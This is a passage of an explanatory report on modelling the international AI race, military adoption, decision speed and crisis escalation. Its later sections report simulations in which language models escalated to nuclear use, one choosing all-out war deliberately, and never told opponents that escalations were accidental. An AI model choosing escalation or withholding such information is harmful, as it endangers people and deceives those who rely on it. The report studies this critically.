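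Distillation raises d because a developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers avoids much of the cost of discovering how to produce them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic favours tighter controls on China, so it has an interest in the accusation. Distillation works only on models that the follower can access, so it can't bring a rival past the latest released model, and a company can limit copying by withholding its best models.

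Theft of a model's weights, by contrast, appears in the equations as a sudden jump in F. If a follower with d = 2 catches up by stealing the leader's best model, its closing rate doesn't change, so it falls behind again as the leader advances. Half of the old gap returns after four months and 86 per cent after a year. Stolen methods could matter for longer because they may raise d. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets of this kind, about the company's AI computing systems. Stolen weights could also benefit the thief in the long run if the model speeds up the thief's research and the thief has the computing power to run it.

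### From the frontier to open-weight models

The second lag determines what everyone else can get, including small states and armed groups. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the state of the art, which corresponds to a closing rate of 4 a year. This estimate and the seven-month lag for Chinese models cover different models over different periods, so they can be expected to disagree even though the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

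The two lags also depend on each other. If a few Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the lag for armed groups would lengthen without changing China's own position. If export controls slowed those companies, the controls would also slow everyone who relies on their published models, including users in allied countries. A model of two states would leave out these effects, but a third stock for publicly available capability would add them with little extra complexity.

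The stock of public AI capability jumps with each release and stays flat in between. A smooth curve is good enough for a twenty-year study, but if the question is whether a particular group could obtain a particular capability this year, the date of the next release matters more than the average growth rate.

### From the laboratory to the armed forces

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a theory of the third lag, which he called adoption-capacity theory. It holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both, and few navies ever mastered them. Suicide bombing cost little, but established groups with settled methods were slow to adopt it. Rich states soon catch up when an innovation requires only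 money, but if it also requires reorganisation, the first adopter can keep its advantage for longer, and a rich but rigid force may fall behind.

An equation of the same form can represent military adoption. Fielded capability M closes its gap to the capability available in the country at an adoption rate s, so the lag is 1/s years. When the leader's capability grows steadily, the lags add up. For example, the leader's armed forces might run two years behind its laboratories, while a rival is seven months behind in the laboratory but its forces adopt within a year. The rival's forces are then 19 months behind the frontier and the leader's are 24, so the rival has the better AI in service. With a seven-month laboratory lag, this happens whenever the rival's adoption lag is more than seven months shorter than the leader's.

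Recent US experience suggests that the closing rate, s, varies widely with what the armed forces are adopting. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers its staff commercial chatbots, and it counted more than a million users within about two months. That count doesn't show that their military work improved. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. If met, that target would put s at about 12 a year.

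Weapons have taken much longer. The Replicator programme, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. Horowitz's theory fits both cases. A chatbot requires little of an organisation, while a fleet of drones needs factories, trained operators, maintenance, and commanders who know when to use it. Two cases are far too few to estimate a parameter, but they are a reason to model chatbots that summarise reports and drones that pick out targets as separate stocks with different adoption rates.

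In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argued that military uses of AI will spread quickly if they derive mostly from civilian technology, leaving the first adopter little lasting advantage, and more slowly if they depend on specifically military research. In the equations, d is high when the technology is mostly civilian, and differences in s then determine who is ahead.

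Faster AI research widens the gap between a country's laboratories and its armed forces if the forces take as long as before to adopt new capabilities. If the frontier gains 10 units a year and the forces are two years behind, the gap is 20 units. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's figure, and the forces are still two years behind, the gap grows to 38 units.

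## Decision speed

A state may take years to answer a rival's build-up because it has to notice the new weapons, approve funding and wait for production. In a crisis, its leaders may have only minutes between a warning and having to choose a response. Modellers can easily confuse the reaction delay in the first case with the decision time in the second, and AI could shorten both. A shorter reaction delay makes an arms race grow faster, while a shorter decision time makes leaders more likely to act on a mistake.

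### Reacting over years

In Richardson's equations, each state responds at once to its rival's arms. Suppose instead that each responds to the arms its rival had D years ago. For two identical states with arms x, the equation becomes

dx/dt = k × (x, D years ago) − a × x + g

When arms grow without limit, they end up growing at a steady yearly rate r, which satisfies

r + a = k × e^(−rD)

The left side rises with r and the right side falls. At r = 0, the left side is a and the right side is k. If reactivity k is greater than restraint a, the two sides are equal only at a positive r, so arms grow without limit however long the delay is. If k is smaller than a, arms settle at the same level as they would without a delay. The delay therefore changes how fast a runaway race grows but can't start or stop one. The table uses k = 0.30 and a = 0.25.

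| Reaction delay | Long-run growth per year | Time for arms to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 14 years |
| 2 years | 3.2% | 22 years |
| 5 years | 2.1% | 34 years |
| 10 years | 1.3% | 53 years |

AI would probably shorten only part of the delay. If a state takes six months to notice its rival's new weapons and eighteen months to buy its own, AI that spotted the weapons immediately would raise growth only from 3.2 to 3.5 per cent a year, and faster factories would have a larger effect.

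If a model defines a race by its growth rate, fewer cases will qualify as races when reactions are slow, as in Wilmes's simulation. With k = 0.35, for example, a two-year delay cuts five-year growth in arms from 65 to 35 per cent, below the 50 per cent threshold that Wilmes used for spending.

Faria and Martynyuk's proof that a long delay can destabilise a race doesn't contradict this, because their equations also delay each state's restraint, making cost and wear depend on the arms a state had D years ago. With a = 0.25 and k = 0.20, their formula gives about 3.5 years as the longest delay at which the race stays stable. Beyond that limit, the two states take turns being ahead, in swings that last about 14 years and keep growing. Faria and Martynyuk also found that an earlier analysis by Hill had set the limit three times too high.

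Whether restraint should have a delay depends on what it represents. Wear acts on the weapons a state has today, so it needs no delay. A parliament that cuts the budget after reading last year's accounts acts late, like the staff in the drone example who ignored the drones on order. A modeller who includes both effects should split restraint into two terms and delay only the budget term.

### Deciding in minutes

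Suppose that a warning system produces two false alarms a year. Staff recognise each one as false at a rate of 0.3 per minute, so the chance that they still haven't done so after T minutes is e^(−0.3T). Leaders act when time runs out. With c for the checking rate,

mistaken responses per year = 2 × e^(−c × T)

| Decision time (T) | Checking rate (c) | Mistaken responses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3 per minute | 0.10 |
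| 5 minutes | 0.3 per minute | 0.45 |
| 5 minutes | 0.6 per minute | 0.10 |

Halving the decision time makes mistakes four and a half times as frequent, but AI that doubles the checking speed cancels this increase. The frequency of mistakes depends only on the product of decision time and checking speed, so a modeller who knows that AI has shortened decision time also needs to know how much it has sped up checking to tell whether the danger has grown.

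The yearly figures would be far too high for nuclear weapons, since no state has ever launched one in response to a false alarm. Leaders and officers don't act automatically when time runs out. In 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko warning system falsely showed an American attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. If leaders act on only one in a thousand unresolved alarms, every figure in the last column falls by a factor of a thousand, but the ratios between them, which are the useful part of the illustration, stay the same.

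Faster analysis also can't help before the data arrives. Some evidence arrives only when a second sensor, such as a ground radar, can see the object. If this takes four minutes, a decision time of ten minutes leaves six for checking, and a decision time of five minutes leaves one. In that case, cutting the decision time from ten minutes to five raises mistaken responses from 0.33 to 1.48 a year, and doubling the checking rate brings them down only to 1.10. AI would have to check six times as fast to make up for the lost time. AI therefore helps most where analysts have more data than they can read, and least where they are waiting for data.

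An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than fifteen minutes. Detecting the launch and sending an order take part of that time, so five to ten minutes is a reasonable range for the decision itself.

The checking rate is much harder to estimate. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several ways AI could raise it. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise a faulty sensor, which would help because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Agahi warns that such systems may detect a launch correctly but lack the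 political context to judge whether it is an attack. Their reliability is also hard to establish in advance. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that developers would have to train them on simulated data because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks.

### Whether people heed the machine

AI raises the checking rate only if people use its advice well. Some people tend to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias), and some tend to reject its advice even when the evidence favours it (algorithm aversion). Both tendencies have contributed to deaths in air defence. In 2003, two Patriot missile accidents killed three people, partly because the automated identification failed and the established practice was to default to automated settings. In 1988, the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes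 correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, said it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. People with the least familiarity with AI changed their answer after AI advice 19 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 29 per cent among people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. These rates measure reliance on the AI, not error, because some of the advice was right.

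Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent, but those trials include many in which the advice was right. A modeller needs the rates for trials with wrong advice only, which are estimated at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

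Suppose that an AI wrongly confirms one false alarm in twenty and that staff who accept the confirmation stop checking. With two false alarms a year, automation bias adds 0.008 mistaken responses a year if staff behave like the cadets and 0.018 if they behave like the civilians. The formula gives 0.005 a year from all other causes when the decision time is ten minutes and the checking rate is 0.6. More decision time doesn't reduce the mistakes caused by automation bias.

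Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, so Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably inflated, because they counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. It therefore seems to include many rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

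The cadets were also an unusual group. Only 45 per cent of those invited took part, and Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A more fundamental limit for modellers is that the harder rounds hid more of the aircraft and also allowed less time, so the results can't show how checking improves with time alone.

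Two Israeli experiments came closer to real conditions by using a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes how he and two colleagues asked participants to approve or reject strikes. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI, especially when many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, though approval rates alone don't measure whether participants approved the right strikes.

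Other evidence suggests that military staff are selective about AI. In experiments by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, some human control and international oversight. The survey measured attitudes, and officers may behave differently under pressure.

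Aversion to AI weakens the case for using it to make up for short decision times. If staff in the five-minute example ignore the AI in half of the cases where it would have helped, the checking rate rises from 0.3 to only 0.45. That leaves 0.21 mistaken responses a year, about twice as many as with full use of the AI. Training that reduces automation bias may not reduce aversion, because the two can have different causes.

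### How much faster targeting has become

The best-known gains in military speed are in choosing targets, not judging warnings. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. They describe this as cutting the time needed by a factor of 100, but that is also the ratio of the two staff numbers, so the figure may measure saved labour rather than speed.

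During the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes, a process that used to take hours or days. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* cites a White House figure of 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. It also reports that the United States hit more targets in the first four days than in six months against the Islamic State group. These were very different wars, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI.

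A faster supply of targets can leave less time to check each one. For example, 20 people working eight hours a day have 16 hours of labour for each target if they handle ten a day, but only 28 minutes if they handle 340. Agahi presents the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), institutions are more to blame than software, because when they reward speed over deliberation, AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander notices that there was a choice.

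Fast targeting could also remove a practical limit on attacks in war. Shereshevsky notes that armed forces have never had to attack every lawful target and often lacked the capacity to do so. In his hypothetical example, a human team finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. A model could easily include this mechanism as a limit on strikes per day that rises with fielded capability.

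Decisions made in minutes can also affect an arms race that lasts for years. A state that can find more targets may want more missiles to hit them, and a rival that fears losing its launchers may want more of them. After the Iran war, the US Navy asked for a 1,200 per cent increase in Tomahawk missile production. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article acknowledges that there is no evidence that AI targeting caused this. The Navy had used up missiles in the war and would have needed replacements anyway.

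### The argument about "flash war"

A flash war is a conflict that escalates at machine speed, before people can intervene. Horowitz explains the fear of such a war. Armed forces adopt AI partly to act faster than an opponent can respond. As conventional war speeds up, a government may worry that it could lose, or that an attack could kill its leaders, before it can decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It may then adopt a policy of launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or authorise subordinates in advance to launch. Time pressure also pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgements.

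The feedback loop in this argument can be written as an equation. Let u be the share of a state's responses that machines choose without human approval. Suppose that careful human approval takes ten minutes, and that a rival that had automated everything would halve the time available. Each state wants to automate in proportion to the shortfall, so if it has eight minutes it wants machines to choose a fifth of its responses. It closes a fixed share q of the gap to that target each year:

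du/dt = q × (target share − u)

Two identical states that follow this rule end up as follows.

| Decision time before any automation | Share of responses machines choose | Decision time that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0% | 10 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 33% | 6.7 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 57% | 4.3 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 75% | 2.5 minutes |

If decision-makers have ten minutes, neither state has a reason to start automating, but if they have eight, the automated share of decisions settles at a third in each state. That share would be 71 per cent if full automation by the rival removed 90 per cent of the available time instead of half. Nobody has measured how much a rival's automation shortens decision time, although this largely determines the strength of the feedback loop.

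The reply to the flash-war argument is that AI also shortens the time people need to decide. Horowitz writes that recognizing a launch faster could "buy back time" for leaders to think. In the example, if AI cut the time for careful approval from ten minutes to eight, states with eight minutes would have no reason to automate. Horowitz adds that armed forces want weapons that work, that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and that nuclear states already plan for rapid conventional defeat. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

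These points are stronger against full automation of nuclear launches than against hasty human decisions. They are also weaker for a state that is behind in AI. In the false-alarm illustration, such a state's mistaken responses rise from 0.10 to 0.45 a year if its rival's faster weapons halve its decision time and its own checking doesn't improve. The rival would suffer from those mistakes, so it has a reason to want the other state's warning systems to be good.

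There is little direct evidence on either side. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, complains that claims about flash war remain untested. In 2023 it ran two crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players faced a rival nuclear power scripted to escalate in every round. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was left uncertain about them. In the opening round, the two groups' choices didn't differ significantly, and most players combined military measures with diplomacy and other measures.

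This is weak evidence against flash war. With so few players, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. More importantly, the experiment varied what the players knew about the rival's AI, not how long they had to decide. The players were also human teams that could talk through their options, which isn't the situation the flash-war argument describes.

Horowitz thinks that a state confident in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, has less reason to take risks with AI because it doesn't have to respond before the missiles land. In the false-alarm illustration, leaders who can wait an hour make practically no mistaken responses, even without AI. AI could remove that hour if it helped a rival track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon, since a launcher can move before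 a strike arrives and the sea is difficult to monitor. A model of nuclear crises should include the survivability of each state's forces, because it determines whether leaders must decide within minutes.

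## Escalation in a crisis

Whether a mistaken response to a warning leads to war depends on how the other side replies, how quickly tension fades, and whether either side does something it can't take back.

### Tension and thresholds

A crisis model can treat tension as a stock. Hostile acts such as troop movements, cyberattacks and air strikes add to it, while time and diplomacy drain it. Let c be the calming rate, the share of tension that fades each day:

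tension today = (1 − c) × tension yesterday + severity of today's act

Suppose the first act has a severity of 10, the two sides take turns replying, with one reply a day, each reply is 0.9 times as severe as the act before it, and c is 0.1. Tension rises from 10 to 39 by day nine, although every act is milder than the last. An observer who watched only the acts would think the crisis was easing from the start. The students in Cronin's experiment made a similar mistake when they judged when the shop was fullest.

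Some acts, such as a nuclear strike, permanently change a crisis because no later concession can undo them. A modeller can represent this with a switch that turns on when tension passes a set level and never turns off. In the table that level is 35, and once the switch is on, each reply is 1.2 times as severe as the act it answers.

| Day | No threshold, c = 0.1 | Threshold at 35, c = 0.1 | Threshold at 35, c = 0.2 |
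|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 35 | 35 | 27 |
| 10 | 38 | 66 | 23 |
| 15 | 33 | 150 | 16 |

Without talks, tension passes 35 on day five. Talks that double the calming rate from the start keep tension below 27, so nobody crosses the threshold. The same talks starting on day six would slow the rise but not stop it, because the acts would already be growing by 20 per cent a day.

### The escalation factor

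The escalation factor, m, is the ratio of a reply's severity to that of the act it answers. Ten replies at m = 1.2 multiply severity by about six, while ten at 0.9 cut it to about a third. The two sides can have different factors. If one replies at 1.5 and the other at 0.6, severity falls by 10 per cent with each pair of replies, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. As with reactivity in Richardson's equations, the product of the two factors determines whether severity rises or falls, so one restrained side can end a crisis that the other would prolong.

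A constant m leaves out surprises. If each reply is instead equally likely to be 1.6 times or 0.5 times as severe as the act before it, a typical crisis of ten replies, five of each kind, still ends at a third of its original severity. But in about 5 per cent of crises at least eight of the ten replies escalate, and severity ends more than ten times as high as it began. Those rare crises matter most to a government, so a modeller should draw m at random for each exchange and report how often runs cross a threshold.

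### What could set m

History is a poor guide to the size of m. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, points out that governments have only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and that every great-power crisis in that time ended without nuclear use. The record may therefore make leaders look more restrained than they would be under greater pressure. Games with human experts are expensive to repeat, so researchers also use language models, which can play thousands of simulated crises.

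*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study in which a language model controlled eight fictitious nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored each action by its severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use.

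With GPT-3.5, in the scenario that began without an attack, the average score per nation rose from about 10 to 26, or 7 or 8 per cent a day. This gives an m of 1.07 or 1.08, which is only a rough estimate because the score adds up all of a nation's acts and doesn't match replies to the acts that prompted them. Most of the other models' scores also ended higher than they began, but most of the increases weren't statistically significant.

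Scores in some runs jumped by more than half in a single day, which a constant m can't reproduce. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7 per cent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. All the models kept adding to their military capacity although they could have disarmed, so the simulated crises also contributed to an arms race.

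Any estimate of m depends on the scale used to score severity. On Rivera and colleagues' scale, nuclear use scores 2.1 times as high as violence (60/28). If they had numbered their six categories from one to six, the ratio would be 1.2. On Payne's scale, a limited nuclear strike scores 4.5 times as high as all-out conventional war. A modeller who takes m from one study therefore has to set the thresholds on that study's scale too.

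### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so each could respond only to earlier turns.

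The players chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital. Payne adapted the options from the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Each had a value between −95 and 1,000 that the players couldn't see.

In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for threats, while League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) uses it for tactical nuclear use. Both can be right, since each figure means 20 of 21 games.

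The figure for nuclear use may be too high, however, because Payne counts every action with a value of 450 (a limited nuclear strike) or more. This includes threats to destroy cities (850) and a final warning (950), which involve no explosion. Payne also reports three cases in which a player made such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the threats did not have their full effect on territory.

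Payne treats a player's failure to back down as evidence that nuclear threats rarely deter. After 268 nuclear acts, including signals, the opponent chose a milder action only 25 per cent of the time. For acts of 450 or more, the figure is 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in an appendix. These percentages give the share of replies with m below 1, but not the size of m, and they don't separate opponents that held steady from those that escalated. Without a matching figure for replies to conventional attacks, they also can't show whether nuclear acts made opponents more or less likely to back down. Payne has published the full results, so a modeller could calculate m for every reply.

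No player chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The players' mildest action was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, in about 7 per cent of moves.

### Accidents and deadlines

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a player chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the computer would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only that player learned that this was an accident. There were 46 accidents, in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted players to consider telling their opponent that an accident was unintended, but no player did. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

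All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of the accidental cases and several tactical strikes in the other, and the computer escalated both choices to all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game.

Accidents happened in about 7 per cent of moves. At that rate, each accident would have to multiply severity by about 2.6 to cancel, on average, the calming effect of m = 0.9. In Payne's game, an accident that raised the mildest nuclear signal by three steps would multiply its severity by 2.8, and a one-step accident would multiply it by 1.4. Accidents of this size would therefore usually slow de-escalation but not reverse it. This assumes that the opponent responds to an accident as if it were deliberate. If the two sides had a trusted way to explain accidents, m would apply only to deliberate acts.

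Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the player holding more territory won. Half of those twelve ended well before the deadline because one side had already won outright. The average action is on Payne's scale, and the wins exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
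|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much when games had a deadline, reaching 450 or more in all eight of them, compared with one of its six games without a deadline. Payne suggests that its training had given it a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override.

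The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, and Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the two effects. A deadline in a game differs from most political deadlines because it ends the game. A player who attacks on the last turn never faces a reply, so the main reason for restraint disappears. A government that misses a deadline still has to live with its rival. A modeller could let m rise as a deadline approaches, but should still include the harm from the rival's reply.

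### The rules of the game

League and Dawson had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and at first found little escalation. The players tested or demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. But when they instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

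League and Dawson conclude that escalation may depend on the objectives a game sets. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead attribute escalation to the training data, because writing about nuclear strategy contains far more reasoning about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also differs from Payne's in that players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu.

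Payne's scoring supports their suspicion. In his game, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough gain wins the game. A player who concedes therefore loses territory unless the opponent concedes at least as much, which may be why no player conceded. If m depends on what states want, a model should give a higher m to a state that wants to change a border than to a state that would accept the current border.

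Payne's briefings also pushed the players towards force. Payne told them in one scenario that "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. The briefings described one state's leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini, for example, cited that reputation when explaining its moves.

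Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently when given the same briefings, and that each kept its style whichever state it led. This is good evidence that the models differ, but weak evidence of how much they escalate on average, because every player received briefings of this kind.

### Comparison with people

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six language models the same briefings and menus of options as student groups in four simulations at American universities, on subjects including Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of decisions. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about what random choice would produce with three to six options per decision.

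Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, though the students' increase was smaller. This suggests an m above 1 for people too, at least early in a crisis. But instructors wrote the menus, so the second round may have offered harsher options, and one step is too little to estimate a trend. The comparison also appears to rest on a single group's choice for each decision, so it doesn't measure how often two groups of students would have agreed.

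Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Human teams can argue, as the players did in the crisis games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In Payne's game, one language model makes every decision for its state, with no ministers or allies to challenge it and no officers to refuse its orders. The model also has nothing to lose, and Payne suggests that fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev hold back in 1962 and that language models may lack it.

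These results also go out of date quickly. Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the models he tested, and the ones that Rivera and colleagues tested date from 2023. The studies help show what m depends on, such as a state's aims, a deadline or the identity of the player, but they don't justify any particular value of m for a government.

The behaviour of language models matters more directly if governments take their advice. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that chatbots already advise human strategists, though nobody is letting them launch missiles. Suppose a government would reply at m = 0.9 on its own and its AI adviser recommends 1.2. If the government's replies are a weighted average of the two, giving the adviser a weight of one third raises m to 1.0, and the crisis no longer fades.

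### Attacking a rival's AI programme

The AI race could cause a crisis if a state attacked its rival's data centres or research to avoid falling behind, secure a lead, or stop the rival from reaching AGI first. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about this danger. Its designers want to learn when competitors would turn to cyberattacks or military force, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the early results as initial observations and hypotheses, so they can suggest links to include in a model but cannot measure how strong those links are.

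Attacks of this kind have occurred in Intelligence Rising, an older game in which players act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop whoever is ahead from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said that this concern had grown over time.

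A small calculation shows why beliefs about timing matter. A state gains from attacking if

s × P × L > K

where P is the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead before the state can protect itself, L is the loss if that happens, s is the chance that an attack prevents it, and K is the cost of attacking, including the rival's retaliation. With L = 100, K = 40 and s = 0.5, the state attacks only if P is above 80 per cent.

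Suppose the state needs three years to protect itself. If it believes the rival has a 20 per cent chance of success each year, P is 49 per cent and it holds back. If it believes the chance is 50 per cent a year, P is 88 per cent and it attacks, even though the rival's programme could be the same in both cases.

The cost K of an attack rises with the escalation factor m, because a higher m means the rival replies more harshly. If K fell to 20, the state would attack even at P = 49 per cent. A low m therefore ends crises sooner but can make starting one more tempting. Something similar happened to GPT-5.2 in Payne's games without deadlines, where opponents learned that it would hold back and escalated against it.

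### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to create stability. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without suffering a devastating reply. Under this proposal, if one state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by covertly spoiling training runs or, at the extreme, by physically destroying data centres. Each state knows this and so doesn't try. The proposal also includes limits on the spread of AI capabilities and efforts to stay competitive.

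In system dynamics terms, MAIM is a balancing loop, because a larger lead brings a stronger threat of sabotage, which discourages the leader from extending that lead. But any sabotage also adds to tension. The crisis that follows fades if m is below 1, so the loop can still limit the lead, but if m is above 1, an attack meant to slow a research project can start a war.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 don't refute this, because they hit only a few buildings in small states without nuclear weapons. The objection is weaker against covert sabotage, which needs access to only a few important systems.

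Mazarr also argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If each of two states has a 5 per cent chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the threshold for attack, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years is 64 per cent.

Mazarr also objects to the analogy with nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, neither side gained by striking first because the other could retaliate after any attack. Under MAIM, each side stands ready to strike first, and he fears a hair-trigger balance.

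### Gradual or sudden

Much of this dispute depends on how AI will improve. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would justify a war. He adds that US officials assume their country will stay ahead and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also sees no fixed threshold but draws a more worrying conclusion. The gap between the two sides is what matters, and a small lead could grow rapidly once one of them automates AI research. In the growth equation for frontier capability, this is the case of strong feedback, with φ above 1. The paper also considers whether China would expect to lose its place as a great power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China's leaders did expect this, L would be very large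 and they might attack even at a low P.

A slow transition has dangers too. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main risk is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states can misjudge one another, and that faster progress could therefore improve stability. In the illustration of mistaken conclusions, shortening the period from ten years to three cuts the chance of a mistake from 64 to 26 per cent. But faster progress also raises P in the calculation above, so it could strengthen a lagging state's reason to attack deliberately. Which effect is larger depends on how much warning the state has and how long it needs to protect itself.

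### Riding out an attack

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is nearly the opposite of MAIM. It aims to make sure the United States avoids disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win or slow the race. It would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

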